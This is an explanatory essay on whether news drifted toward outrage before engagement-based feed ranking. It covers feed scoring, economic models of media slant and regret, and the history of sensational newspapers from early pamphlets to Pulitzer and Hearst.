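# Did news media drift toward outrage before algorithms optimized for engagement?

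## What the question asks and how a ranked feed works

A social media feed is a scrolling list of posts that software selects and orders. On platforms such as Facebook and X (formerly Twitter), the software orders posts largely by predicted engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Newspapers and broadcasters were competing for attention long before this software existed. News organisations now publish in these feeds, and critics often blame the ranking software for the anger in news and politics. The question is how far the older competition had already pushed the news toward outrage, and how much the software has added since.

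One side holds that the software produces much of the outrage. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) quotes the psychologist William Brady and his co-authors, who argue that ranking software exploits biases in how people learn from one another because engineers build it to capture attention. Those biases favour what Brady's group calls PRIME content: prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional.

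The other side argues that people's appetite for negative news is older than social media. Joe Watson and David Stillwell told the Cambridge Judge Business School that social media users generally share negative articles more than positive ones, though sports news is an exception. Stillwell added that they knew before they started that people pay more attention to negative news and are more likely to read it.

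Brady accepts much of this. In Popular Science's *Social media really is making us more morally outraged*, he calls moral outrage deeply ingrained, online and offline, and says that platform design can amplify it in some contexts. Stafford, in *The better algorithms of our nature*, points out that an enduring weakness for negativity cannot explain why the level of anger changes from year to year. That seems right, but it doesn't show that software is the cause, because events, the people who post and the number of competing outlets also change from year to year.

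Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks it is a mistake to choose between blaming users and blaming algorithms. His *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) discusses the complaints that people on Twitter are too negative and that Twitter's algorithm rewards negativity, and argues that such effects come from users and software acting on each other. If he is right, no single percentage can divide the blame between them. Most of the evidence can still help answer what would change if a particular part of the system were different.

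### Four things that people call outrage

Part of the disagreement is about what words mean. Suppose a local paper runs the headline "Council delays Mill Street bridge repairs until spring". An editor could rewrite it in at least four ways.

| Term | Meaning | The headline rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Sensationalism | Subjects or presentation chosen to arouse and hold attention, such as crime, disaster, close-ups and dramatic sound | "Watch the terrifying moment a lorry skids on crumbling bridge" |
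| Negativity | Unfavourable tone or subject matter, whether or not the text blames anyone | "Bridge repairs slip again as costs and queues grow" |
| Moral outrage | Anger at a perceived wrong, directed at whoever the speaker holds responsible | "They knew the bridge was failing and did nothing. Shame on this council" |
| Out-group hostility | Expressed contempt or anger toward the opposing party or group | "Typical Blues: they'd let the whole town drown to save a penny" |

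The sensational version accuses nobody, and the lorry may be undamaged. The negative version is nearly as dull as the original. Moral outrage needs a wrong and a culprit but not a party, so a loyal Blue voter could share that headline about a Blue council. The hostile version barely mentions the bridge and treats being a Blue as the offence. Hard news, meaning news of politics, government, the economy and other public affairs, can be written in any of these four ways.

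These distinctions matter because readers respond to each kind of language differently. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 analysis of Facebook and Twitter posts by Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, in which language about the political out-group had an effect on sharing about 4.8 times as strong as that of negative language and about 6.7 times as strong as that of moral-emotional language. Counting negative words in a century of newspapers therefore doesn't measure partisan contempt, even roughly. Anger alone is ambiguous too. Milli and colleagues asked people how angry the author of each tweet was and, for political tweets only, whether the author was expressing animosity toward an out-group. A furious tweet about a late train would rate as angry, but the second question wouldn't apply because the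 tweet isn't political.

### From candidate posts to a ranked list

Engagement-based ranking means ordering posts for each user by a weighted sum of predicted engagement. X set out the steps in a January 2026 description of its "For You" feed. When a user opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere on the platform that resemble what the user has engaged with before. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked or muted accounts. For each post that remains, a machine-learned model estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering, and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and sorts:

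score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

Before sorting, the system marks down repeated posts by the same author so that one account doesn't fill the screen. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, which push a post down. Other platforms use the same basic rule. According to Meta (2022), a post rises in Instagram's feed the more likely a user is to take an action on it and the more heavily the company weighs that action.

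A made-up example shows what the weights do. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of liking a calm report about the bridge and a 1% chance of replying to it, while the chances for the hostile "Typical Blues" post are 3% and 4%. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10, the calm report scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 and the hostile post scores 0.03 + 0.40 = 0.43, so the hostile post ranks first. With a reply weight of 0.5, the scores become 0.055 and 0.050, and the calm report ranks first even though the user's habits haven't changed. The formula has no term for hostility. It favors the hostile post in the first case only because, in this example, people are more likely to reply to it.

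The probabilities come from past behaviour. In Narayanan's summary, the software predicts how a user will respond to a post from how similar users responded to similar posts. These predictions are poor guides to what any one person will do. He notes that on most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%. He thinks these systems are powerful in the aggregate because they are good at finding posts that will catch on with large numbers of people.

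Companies use engagement to rank posts because they can measure it for every post they show. A company may care more about revenue, or about whether users are still around next year, but it can't trace either back to the choice of one post at one moment. Engagement is thus a proxy, and "platforms maximize engagement" can refer to goals at several levels. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish company-wide goals such as daily active users, team goals that run for six to twelve months, the measures used to decide whether to launch a new feature after a test of a week or two, and the terms in the ranking formula itself. A company can pursue loyal users at the top level and still put predicted replies in the formula. The formula is usually the level that matters in a dispute about outrage. Below, "objective" means the quantity that engineers build a ranking system to maximize.

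Real formulas are also more complicated than the sum above. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they often contain hundreds more terms, including scores for a post's quality that don't depend on who is viewing it. Outsiders have seen only parts of these formulas. Twitter published its engagement weights in 2023, a first for a major platform according to a separate essay by Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. But Twitter withheld the trained models and the data behind them, so outsiders couldn't run the system to see which posts it would pick. X has since released more, including core ranking details in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

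### When the feeds changed

"Before algorithms" needs a date, and the platforms did not all switch at once.

- **2006–2009:** Facebook's News Feed began as an algorithmic selection of friends' activity. By March 2009 the company had turned it into a real-time stream, according to Adweek's *Facebook's Latest News Feed Redesign* (2009).
- **October 2009:** Facebook's *Simplifying the Stream* (2009) announced two views. News Feed would show popular stories, which an algorithm picked partly by counting likes and comments, and Live Feed would show recent ones.
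- **2010–2013:** Facebook's EdgeRank formula used weights that engineers set by hand, with newer items generally near the top. Machine learning later replaced it. By August 2013 a typical user had about 1,500 possible stories a day, and Facebook scored them and showed about 300, as Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?* reported.
- **2012:** YouTube, which had been recommending videos by predicted clicks, moved to predicted watch time.
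- **February–March 2016:** Twitter offered users an option to see the "best Tweets first", and turned it on by default within weeks.
- **March–June 2016:** Instagram's *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* (2016) announced a ranked order, which had reached all users by 7 June, according to Owen (2016).
- **2016:** ByteDance launched TikTok with recommendation at its core.
- **2021:** Reddit moved to predicted engagement.

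Accounts disagree about whether Facebook's News Feed was ever chronological. Deccan Herald says Facebook abandoned reverse-chronological order in October 2009, and that protest groups drew hundreds of thousands of members. Motherboard says the feed was never straightforwardly chronological, but Adweek, writing at the time, suggests it was for some months in 2009. Ranked social feeds can't have affected the news before 2006, and likes and comments had little chance to shape what Facebook users saw before late 2009. The period from then to 2016 is mixed, because Facebook ranked its feed and Twitter mostly did not.

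Virality also came before ranking. After Twitter added a retweet button, a post could spread from follower to follower without any predictive software. Narayanan describes Twitter before 2016 as working almost entirely this way. An angry tweet in 2014 could reach millions of strangers because people kept retweeting it.

### Compared with what?

Researchers use "amplification" to mean the extra exposure that a ranking rule gives to content, and a measurement of it is meaningful only if the baseline is stated. People use "what the algorithm does" to describe three different comparisons, and they often quote the result of one as if it answered another.

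The narrowest is the ranking comparison, which sets a ranked feed against an unranked one while the posts and the people stay the same. Milli and colleagues ran one with 806 users in February 2023. Their browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker would have shown each user, and the researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in shuffled order. The ranker favoured hostile posts. Even this design can fail to isolate the effect of ranking, because a ranked feed like X's also draws on accounts that the user doesn't follow, so the pool of posts can change along with the order.

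The answer also depends on whether one counts the share of posts that are hostile or the number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 paper on a group of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016. Those users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. A ranked feed could therefore show people more hostile posts even if the share stayed the same.

The objective comparison keeps the ranker and changes what it maximizes. YouTube made such a change in 2012, when it switched from predicted clicks to watch time. Ranking by predicted clicks had filled the site with clickbait thumbnails. After the switch, clicks fell in the short term, but more users kept coming back in the long term. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) makes a similar comparison in simulation. It uses a copy of X's ranker with a pool of 50,000 users, predicts replies, retweets, likes and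 quotes, and varies only the rule for combining the predictions into a score. Such results are evidence about whether optimizing for engagement is worse than optimizing for something else, but they don't show what life would be like without rankers.

The system comparison is between a media world with rankers and one without them, after publishers, politicians and ordinary users have all had time to adjust what they produce. It is by far the hardest comparison to carry out. When a platform moves a few thousand people to a chronological feed, they still read posts written for everybody else's ranked feed. Cunningham and colleagues raise the same concern about the platforms' own long-running tests, which measured effects on viewers but not on producers or peers. A ranking comparison could therefore find almost no effect even if rankers had changed the whole supply of news. It could also overstate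 the effect of rankers, since publishers would still compete without them and might have arrived at the same headlines anyway. Finding out whether news drifted toward outrage before engagement algorithms requires the system comparison, and the closest thing to a world without rankers is the past, which differed in many other ways.

### What a chronological feed measures

Most ranking comparisons use a reverse-chronological feed as the baseline. It shows the newest posts first, without predicting engagement. The feed reflects whom people chose to follow, but it may not be a pure measure of demand.

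A chronological feed rewards volume. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models such a feed as giving each followed account visibility strictly in proportion to how much it posts, regardless of how much the user has engaged with it. If someone follows nine accounts that post once a day and a tenth that posts 31 times a day, the tenth supplies 31 of the 40 daily posts, more than three quarters of the feed. Facebook (2021) justifies ranking partly on the grounds that acquaintances who post often can bury posts from the people a user is closest to. The company has an interest in saying so, but the arithmetic holds regardless. A partisan outlet that posts around the clock would do well under this rule even if its followers would rather see less of it.

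Fortune (2016) observed that strict chronological order made what users saw fairly random, since they missed whatever appeared long before or after they checked. Instagram said its users missed 70% of their feeds on average before it introduced ranking.

Milli and colleagues point out that even if a ranked feed contains more anger than the chronological one, this doesn't prove that the software exploited anyone. A user may follow a newspaper and want its angriest columns but have no way to subscribe to those alone, in which case the ranker is showing them what they want. What people do is evidence of their revealed preference, and what they say when asked is their stated preference. To tell the two apart, Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one they were shown, and built a third feed from the tweets each user said they valued most. That feed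 is also imperfect, because people may say they want less anger than they would happily read.

Finally, the two feeds in a test often differ in more than engagement prediction. Cunningham and colleagues note that the ordinary ranked feed includes quality terms, while the "chronological" version typically keeps some quality filters and rules for variety. They cite two studies in which the chronological feed carried more low-quality content than the ranked one. In both, the platform had built quality measures into its ranking, so turning off the ranking also removed some of the quality control.

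## What economic models predict

Economists can model what people would read with or without ranking software by making assumptions about what readers want and what earns a publisher or platform money. The four models below conflict in places, mostly because they start from different assumptions about what people want from the news. None of them has a variable for outrage. Two are about political bias in newspapers, one is about time that users wish they hadn't spent online, and one is about extreme content, so applying any of them to outrage requires a further assumption.

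### Readers who like to have their beliefs confirmed

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) assumes that readers enjoy news that fits what they already believe, and that newspapers can slant a story without printing anything false. In its example, two newspapers report a rise in US unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%, and each leaves out whatever would weaken its slant. One runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", with the number of people out of work, a gloomy economist and a photograph of a queue for benefits. The other runs "Turnaround in Sight", with the small size of the increase and a cheerful stock-market strategist.

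In the model, a paper receives data d and reports n = d + s, where s is the slant. A reader with belief b who buys the paper at price P gets

utility = u − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

Here u is the basic value of reading a paper. The term with χ is the reader's dislike of slant as such, and the term with φ is the discomfort of reading news that clashes with the reader's beliefs. The reader's ideal report is a weighted average of the data and the belief, and it lies halfway between the two if χ and φ are equal.

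If φ is zero, readers want only accuracy, so no paper slants and a second paper only lowers the price. If φ is positive and all readers share a belief, a lone paper slants toward that belief, and a competitor adopts the same slant. The two split the readers and compete the price down to zero (the model ignores printing costs), but the news is no more accurate than before. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest foreign countries and crime as topics on which readers may share a prejudice.

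When readers disagree, competition makes each newspaper more slanted. Suppose readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to +1. A single newspaper that wants to sell to everyone slants toward the middle, at 0. Two competing newspapers slant toward −1.5 and +1.5, positions more extreme than any reader's beliefs. If readers dislike slant as much as they dislike news that contradicts their beliefs, and the data are neutral (0), the newspaper slanting toward +1.5 reports 0.75, although even a reader at +1 would prefer 0.5.

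Competing papers slant their news beyond the views of their most extreme readers because doing so lets them charge more. When two papers are similar, readers in the middle will switch for a small discount, so both papers have to keep their prices low. As the papers move apart, a discount wins over fewer readers and both can charge more. Moving outward also loses a paper some market share, and the two effects balance at 1.5. Competition causes the extra slant, since a single owner of two papers would slant them in opposite directions but no further than the most extreme readers.

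This result is fragile. If readers' beliefs are very far apart, the two papers move back toward the middle, because readers there would otherwise buy neither. The result also requires that the papers charge a cover price. For a free website or broadcaster funded by advertising, only the market-share effect remains, which in this model pulls outlets toward the centre. The overshoot therefore describes rival subscription papers better than free outlets competing for clicks.

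Slant also need not involve outrage, since "Turnaround in Sight" is slanted but cheerful. But some beliefs are about who is to blame. Mullainathan and Shleifer mention readers who think corporate executives are crooks and would rather read about their indictments than their accomplishments. If readers' beliefs include contempt for the other party, a paper that slants toward them will print more hostility toward that party, and a new competitor can make it print even more, all without software. In 2005 the two economists already suspected that new entrants, especially in television, were making American media more partisan. They found one beneficiary of divided papers, a hypothetical "conscientious reader" who reads both sides and pieces together what each left out.

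### Owners who want to push a line

Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006), in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, put the source of bias in the owner's office. They wanted to explain why most big-city American dailies openly sided with a party in 1870, while most called themselves independent, at least loosely, by 1920. In their model readers want information. The owner also wants to help one political side, out of conviction or because a politician is paying. When the paper has uncovered a story, it can either print it or suppress it:

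gain from printing = C(a − c) + rθ

In the model, a newspaper suppresses a story when the owner's political loss is larger than the profit from the extra readers the story would attract. This happens when θ is below −C(a − c)/r. Here θ is the political content of the story, which is negative if the story hurts the owner's side, and r is how much the owner gains or loses per unit of θ. C is the number of people who buy the paper only if it carries a real story, a is the advertising revenue per reader, and c is the cost of printing a copy.

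Suppose printing a story would lose the owner political favours worth $150, and each extra copy sold brings in one cent after printing costs. If the story sells 10,000 extra copies, it earns $100 and the owner suppresses it. If the city grows and the story sells 20,000 extra copies, it earns $200 and the owner prints it. Cheaper newsprint and higher advertising revenue have the same effect because they raise the profit on each copy. The paper also spends more on reporters because it will use more of what they find.

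Competition also raises C. A monopoly can sell to everyone who wants a newspaper, however uninformative it is. When a town has two papers, the one that prints the story takes readers from the one that doesn't. Gentzkow and colleagues also cite a model by Besley and Prat in which a politician must bribe every paper to keep a secret, so each new paper raises the total cost of the bribes.

The two newspaper models predict different effects of competition because they differ on who is willing to pay for bias. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, readers are, so papers that compete for divided readers supply more bias. In the model by Gentzkow and colleagues, owners pay for bias in lost sales, so anything that makes readers more valuable reduces it. Gentzkow and colleagues also assume that papers can't spin or fabricate stories, which rules out the product that biased readers buy in the other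 model.

Both models could be right about different times and places. A newspaper that depends on party patronage seems to fit the owner's model, and a cable channel targeting a particular audience seems closer to the readers' model. Gentzkow and colleagues assume that the owner's political benefit doesn't depend on how many people read the newspaper. But an owner who wants to sway voters also benefits more politically from a large audience, and then a bigger market reduces bias only if sales income grows faster than the political benefit.

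Neither model implies that bigger markets make the news calmer. In the owner's model, C counts the extra readers a story brings in, whether they come for information or for a thrill. If a lurid murder sells more copies than a report on city contracts, the growth that frees a paper from its party also gives it more reason to lead with the murder. Partisanship could therefore fall while sensationalism rises, and a history that inferred one trend from the other would then be wrong.

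### Users who regret what they consume

Both newspaper models assume that readers' choices are a fair guide to what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) drops that assumption. It compares a platform to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because the guests keep emptying it. Some guests may be hoping that the host will take the chips away, whereas refilling a bowl of salad would probably be fine.

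Their user has an impulsive self and a considered self, and only the considered self's wishes count toward welfare. The user goes through a feed one item at a time. Each item is worth v on average to the considered self, as long as it still wants to be there, and costs W, the value of doing something else instead. After each item, the considered self wants to continue with probability q. But each item also hooks the impulsive self with probability p, which the authors call "moreishness", and then the user goes on to the next item regardless. The considered self can leave only after an item that fails to hook. On average, for a user who visits at all,

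items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The term with q in each formula covers the part of the session that the user wants. The term with p covers the scrolling after that, which adds to engagement and subtracts from welfare. The results below use the illustrative values v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
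| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| Anything higher | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length would count every step down the table as progress, until sessions had doubled and the user was getting nothing out of them. At the next step, the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can vary only moreishness, the content that maximizes engagement leaves the user with zero welfare. The result is the same when moreish content is also more valuable, although welfare can then rise with engagement for a while before it falls.

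This can happen even when the platform wants users to be happy, as it does in the model, because it treats long sessions as evidence that they are. Better content also lengthens sessions, so the platform is sometimes right, but it can't tell when from session length alone. In the model, when the most engaging content isn't the best, it is either more moreish or holds the user's interest for longer while giving less per item, like a string of instructional videos where one short one would do. Maximizing engagement does little harm if nothing available is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable.

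The model doesn't settle whether people click on angry posts on impulse or because they value them on reflection. If they click on impulse and regret it, an engagement-based feed will show too many of these posts. Finding out requires asking users as well as observing them. The same reasoning suggests that the way news is sold matters. Someone who renews a newspaper subscription makes one considered decision about hundreds of issues, whereas a newsstand headline is aimed at a passer-by's impulse, much like a post in a feed. The model therefore gives more reason to expect feeds to be worse than subscription newspapers than to expect them to be worse than tabloids.

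The model may also be too optimistic. In it, the user's considered self knows how visits turn out on average and stays away if they aren't worth it. A platform can therefore use up all the benefit of its service, but it can't leave the user worse off than without it. A less far-sighted user could end up worse off.

### Shares, extremes and the feedback loop

In the chips model, a user's bad habits affect only that user. In a ranked feed, what one person does changes what others see. In 2026 Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, in *Ranking for engagement*, modelled this loop:

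1. Each user has an opinion on some question of fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Opinions cluster around the truth, with fewer people further out, and so do the available news items.
2. A user sees a ranked list and clicks on something. Most users prefer items from their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top. Before clicking, users can tell which side an item is on but not how extreme it is.
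3. Having read the item, the user may like or share it if it is close to their own opinion. Users with extreme opinions do this more often than moderates.
4. The platform adds 1 to the item's popularity for the click, plus η if the user also liked or shared it, and re-sorts the list for the next user.

If η is large, the items that extreme users share move to the top. Moderates then click on them because they are at the top, and those clicks help to keep them there. The authors derive an approximate formula for where the clicks end up:

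clicks at position y ∝ (1 + η × μ(y)) × f(y)

Here f(y) is how common items at position y are, and μ(y) is how much liking and sharing those items get from the people who click on them. When η is zero, the sharing term vanishes and clicks cluster around the truth, as the items do. As η grows, clicks instead follow the pattern of sharing, which peaks once on each side and dips in the middle.

In simulations by Germano and colleagues, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and what people clicked on from 2.4 to 3.6 on the model's scale. The gap between what the two sides clicked on grew from 1.8 to 2.8. Total engagement also rose, so a platform that wants engagement has a reason to choose a high η. They interpret Facebook's 2018 decision to give more weight to shares and reactions as a rise in η. They propose taxing platforms for each like or share, which would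 make a lower η more profitable.

These results depend on who shares. If moderates are as likely to share as extremists, raising η has the opposite effect, and the two measures fall to about 1.7 and 1.3, because most users are near the truth and their shares push accurate items up. The authors cite a study of more than 10 million US Facebook users by Bakshy and co-authors, which found that sharing of hard news was concentrated at the political extremes, while sharing of sport, entertainment and travel was not. The same heavy weight on shares could therefore do harm when a platform applies it to election coverage but not when it applies it to holiday tips.

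The platform in the model can also personalize, by giving less weight to clicks and shares from the other side. This raises engagement and drives the two sides' reading further apart, but it has little effect on the average distance from the truth.

People behave roughly as the model assumes, at least in a laboratory setting. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, recruited hundreds of participants online and showed them ranked lists of up to ten news articles. Each participant clicked on one article and could then highlight it, and these choices re-ordered the list for later participants. One version of the ranking counted only clicks and was the same for everyone. The other gave highlights a large weight and was personalized for left, centre and right participants. Participants'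 clicks were more extreme and more polarized under the second version.

The experiment changed the weight and the personalization together, so only the team's simulations can separate their effects. It tracked what people clicked on, and D'Ignazi and colleagues make no claim about whether anyone's opinions changed. It also provides little direct evidence about anger, because they scored articles by political position. A calm article from the far left therefore counts as more extreme than a furious one from the centre.

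### How a small preference becomes a large difference in exposure

In the model by Germano and colleagues, clicks alone don't favour extreme items because users can't see how extreme an item is until they open it. But headlines often reveal this. The following illustration uses invented numbers to show what happens if people can recognise stories that provoke outrage and are slightly more likely to click on them.

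Suppose 30% of the stories in a pool are outraging, and people click on 6% of the outraging stories they see and 4% of the others. An unranked feed that shows 1,000 stories at random will contain 300 outraging stories, which get 18 clicks, and 700 others, which get 28. With this mild preference, outrage makes up 30% of what people see and 39% of what they click on (18 of 46 clicks).

If a ranker fills a single slot with the story that has the highest click rate, it shows an outraging story every time. Exposure to outrage rises from 30% to 100%, and 1,000 views produce 60 clicks instead of 46. With perfect predictions, the ranker always chooses outrage, however small the preference for it. If the click rates were 4.1% and 4%, outrage would still fill the slot every time, adding about one click per thousand views.

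A longer feed doesn't necessarily dilute the effect. If 30% of the 1,500 stories that Facebook had for a typical user each day in 2013 were outraging, those 450 could have filled all 300 places in the feed. The share would fall back to 30% only for a user who scrolled through all 1,500. Real feeds contain much less outrage than this, partly because ranking systems include rules on variety and terms for quality, and partly because the example makes two unrealistic assumptions about predictions and tastes.

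Real predictions are noisy. Suppose they make each outraging story only three times as likely to be chosen for a slot as each non-outraging story. The odds are then 30 × 3 = 90 to 70, so outraging stories fill 56% of slots. If the predictions were worthless, the share would be 30%, the same as in the pool. So an engineering team could increase the outrage in a feed just by making its predictions more accurate, even if users' tastes and the pool of stories stayed the same.

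Tastes also differ. The 6% average click rate on outraging stories could come from a quarter of users who click on them 15% of the time and three quarters who click on them 3% of the time, with everyone clicking on other stories 4% of the time. A ranker that distinguishes the two groups gets the most clicks by showing the first group only outraging stories and everyone else only other stories. Outrage then makes up 25% of what people see, less than in the unranked feed.

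| How the slot gets filled | Share of views that are outraging | Clicks per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30% | 46 |
| Highest average click rate, perfect predictions | 100% | 60 |
| Highest average click rate, noisy predictions | 56% | 51 |
| Best story for each user, mixed tastes | 25% | 68 |

The illustration assumes a fixed pool of stories, though publishers who noticed which stories won the slot would presumably write more of them. It still suggests caution in interpreting experiments where readers choose between headlines. A small preference in such an experiment is consistent with a very large difference in what a ranked feed shows, or with no increase if tastes are mixed.

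### One front page, or one for each reader

Newspaper editors were selecting stories long before software did. They have more stories than space, and an editor who wants the most readers will lead with the story that has the widest appeal. Unlike an algorithm that personalizes a feed, the editor has to make one choice for everybody.

With the mixed tastes above, an editor who wanted clicks would lead with outrage, because its average click rate is 6%, against 4% for the alternative. Three quarters of readers would prefer the alternative, but the remaining quarter click on outrage often enough to outweigh them. A personalized ranker would show outrage only to that quarter. If they clicked on it 6% of the time instead of 15%, the average would fall to 3.75% and the editor would drop outrage from the front page, but the ranker would still show it to them. A small change in the average can therefore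 move outrage from all of the front page to none of it, while its share of personalized feeds depends on how many people like it even slightly more than the alternative.

The editor also has less information than a ranking algorithm. A front page sells the whole paper, and the next day's sales figures don't show which story led which readers to buy it. A ranking algorithm has a record of each person's response to each post, so it can act on preferences too slight for an editor to notice.

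A personalized feed differs somewhat from a private newspaper. In the model by Germano and colleagues, what a moderate sees still depends on what more extreme users on the same side choose to share. A platform that serves every audience resembles Mullainathan and Shleifer's single owner of two papers, who has no competitive reason to slant the news beyond readers' own views. But the publishers whose stories fill the feed still compete with each other.

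Researchers also need to measure the two kinds of selection differently. One copy of a newspaper shows what all its readers got. A researcher who averaged over users of the personalized feed in the example would find that 25% of posts were outraging, slightly less than in the pool, but would miss that a quarter of users saw only outraging posts.

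## The historical record of sensational newspapers

Printers sold accounts of murder before anyone printed newspapers. In 1551 a Lutheran minister, Burkard Waldis, wrote a German pamphlet about a mother who killed her four children with a hatchet and then killed herself. It is among the earliest sensationalist works, according to *Murder! Mayhem! Social Order!*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of research by the historian Joy Wiltenburg. British printers produced hundreds of crime pamphlets between 1550 and 1700, usually about horrific murders, according to a JSTOR Daily history quoted in Books, Inq.'s *'Twas ever thus …* (2016). They also printed ballads about notorious criminals, which were posted on walls around towns.

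The German writers worked from court testimony but added emotive language and dwelt on the bloody details, often of the killing of small children, according to a Rutgers University review of Wiltenburg's *Crime and Culture in Early Modern Germany*. Money wasn't their only motive, as the book's publisher, University of Virginia Press, says they also searched these crimes for religious meaning. The same pamphlet could serve a minister who wanted to frighten sinners and a printer who wanted to sell copies.

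Early American newspapers were much duller, though their printers needed customers too. *The objectivity norm in American journalism* (Schudson, 2001) reports that in a sample of 1,900 items printed in Benjamin Franklin's *Pennsylvania Gazette* between 1728 and 1765, only 34 touched on politics in Philadelphia or Pennsylvania. Printers filled their pages with foreign news to avoid offending local readers and officials. They were small tradesmen who hoped to do business with everyone in town, and the colonial government could jail them. So whether a commercial press is sensational depends on how many rivals a publisher has, who can punish him, and where the money comes from.

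### Invective that parties paid for

After 1765, as the conflict with Britain grew, staying neutral caused printers more trouble than taking sides. When a few papers tried to report both sides of the debate over the Constitution in 1787 and 1788, supporters of the Constitution cancelled their subscriptions until the papers gave up. Ten years later Congress made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government, and Schudson notes that prosecutors may have charged as many as one in four opposition editors.

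By about 1825 the great majority of American newspapers were party papers. Baldasty (1991), in *The Nineteenth-Century Origins of Modern American Journalism*, describes editors who were proud of their partisanship and often organised for the party as well as writing for it. Subscriptions didn't cover the papers' costs, and parties and officeholders made up the difference, largely through government printing contracts and advertising. Congress helped every paper, whatever its politics, by setting very low postal rates for newspapers from 1792 and by letting printers mail each other copies for free (John and Silberstein-Loeb, *Making News*).

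These papers had tiny audiences by later standards. In 1833 the country's largest, the New York *Courier and Enquirer*, sold 4,500 copies, according to City Journal's *When New York Became the U.S. Media Capital*. Hostility toward the other party was therefore common in American news without a mass market, street sales or any measure of what individual readers liked. This looks like the model by Gentzkow and colleagues in which owners accept lower sales to push a political line. But the cancelled subscriptions of 1788 suggest that readers wanted partisanship too, and the surviving evidence can't separate the influence of owners' politics from that of readers' demand.

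### What the penny papers changed

Benjamin Day launched the New York *Sun* in September 1833 at one cent, when most dailies cost about six. He filled it with police reports and human-interest stories and left plenty of room for advertisements. By 1835 it was selling 15,000 copies a day, according to the textbook chapter *History of Newspapers*. Publishers reported their own sales and had reason to exaggerate, but even considerable exaggeration would not account for the gap between 15,000 and 4,500.

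Two changes in the business made this possible. Penny papers earned their income from advertisers and street sales instead of political parties, as Macmillan's *The Penny Press Era* describes, so they benefited from new readers of any politics. And because newsboys sold the papers on the street, publishers had to attract many of their buyers again with each issue.

In August 1835 the *Sun* ran one of the two most famous penny-press stories, an invented series reporting that the astronomer John Herschel had seen two-legged beavers and bat-winged people on the moon. During the series the paper claimed to sell more than 19,000 copies a day, a figure that nobody checked. The hoax was highly sensational, but it was cheerful and accused nobody.

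In April 1836 someone murdered Helen Jewett, a young prostitute, in a New York brothel, and the police arrested a clerk named Richard Robinson. James Gordon Bennett, who had founded the *Herald* the year before, visited the house and described what he saw. When a jury acquitted Robinson in June, newspapers joined the public in outrage, and one account called the jurors "twelve numbskulls", although Bennett had argued that Robinson was innocent. Walecki (2021), in *True Crime*, adds that the papers showed little interest in Jewett herself and fitted her life to a stock tale of a gentle girl who leaves a good home and falls into vice. This coverage expressed moral outrage in the strict sense, with a wrong and a culprit, in papers that sold for a penny or two. The case probably helped the *Herald*, but no sound figure exists for how much.

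Historians disagree about how new this was. Schudson (1991), in *Preparing the Minds of the People*, suggests that the penny press "invented news" but acknowledges that others think this goes much too far. John and Silberstein-Loeb reject the idea that news became commercial late, because publishers had treated it as a business since the seventeenth century and printers already lived off advertising in the eighteenth. It seems safest to say that the penny papers changed who paid for the news and how each copy reached its buyer.

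They didn't end partisanship. As late as the 1890s, Schudson notes, a standard Republican paper called its own party's rallies "monster meetings" and often didn't cover the Democrats' rallies at all. Democratic papers did the reverse.

### Pulitzer, Hearst and the price of a copy

According to Baldasty, by 1900 advertising supplied as much as two thirds of newspaper revenue, and politics filled only about 15% of an average paper's news space. Some newspapers paid reporters bonuses for stories of suicide, scandal and murder, which directly rewarded sensationalism.

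Most of the new material was harmless, though. One weekend in 1898, the *Pittsburgh Leader* offered articles on eating with chopsticks, egg farming, identical twins in Michigan and women fire fighters. A publisher had one edition to sell to everybody, and advertisers especially wanted to reach the women who did most of the household shopping, so it was profitable to include something for each member of the family. Advertisers could also suppress stories that might anger readers. Baldasty describes a New York department store that asked the city's papers not to report a lawsuit against it, and five complied.

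The fiercest competition was in New York. Joseph Pulitzer built up the *World* with stories of crime, violence, emotion and sex, under headlines such as "Baptized in Blood", and with stunts such as Nellie Bly feigning insanity to report from inside an asylum. William Randolph Hearst, who admired Pulitzer, bought the *Journal* in 1895 and set out to beat him. He hired away Pulitzer's staff, including the artist behind a comic strip about a boy in a yellow nightshirt, which gave "yellow journalism" its name. Both men cut their papers' prices to a penny. According to American Heritage, the *Journal*'s sales rose from 30,000 copies when Hearst bought it to more than 400,000 a day by 1897 and well over a million during the war with Spain in 1898.

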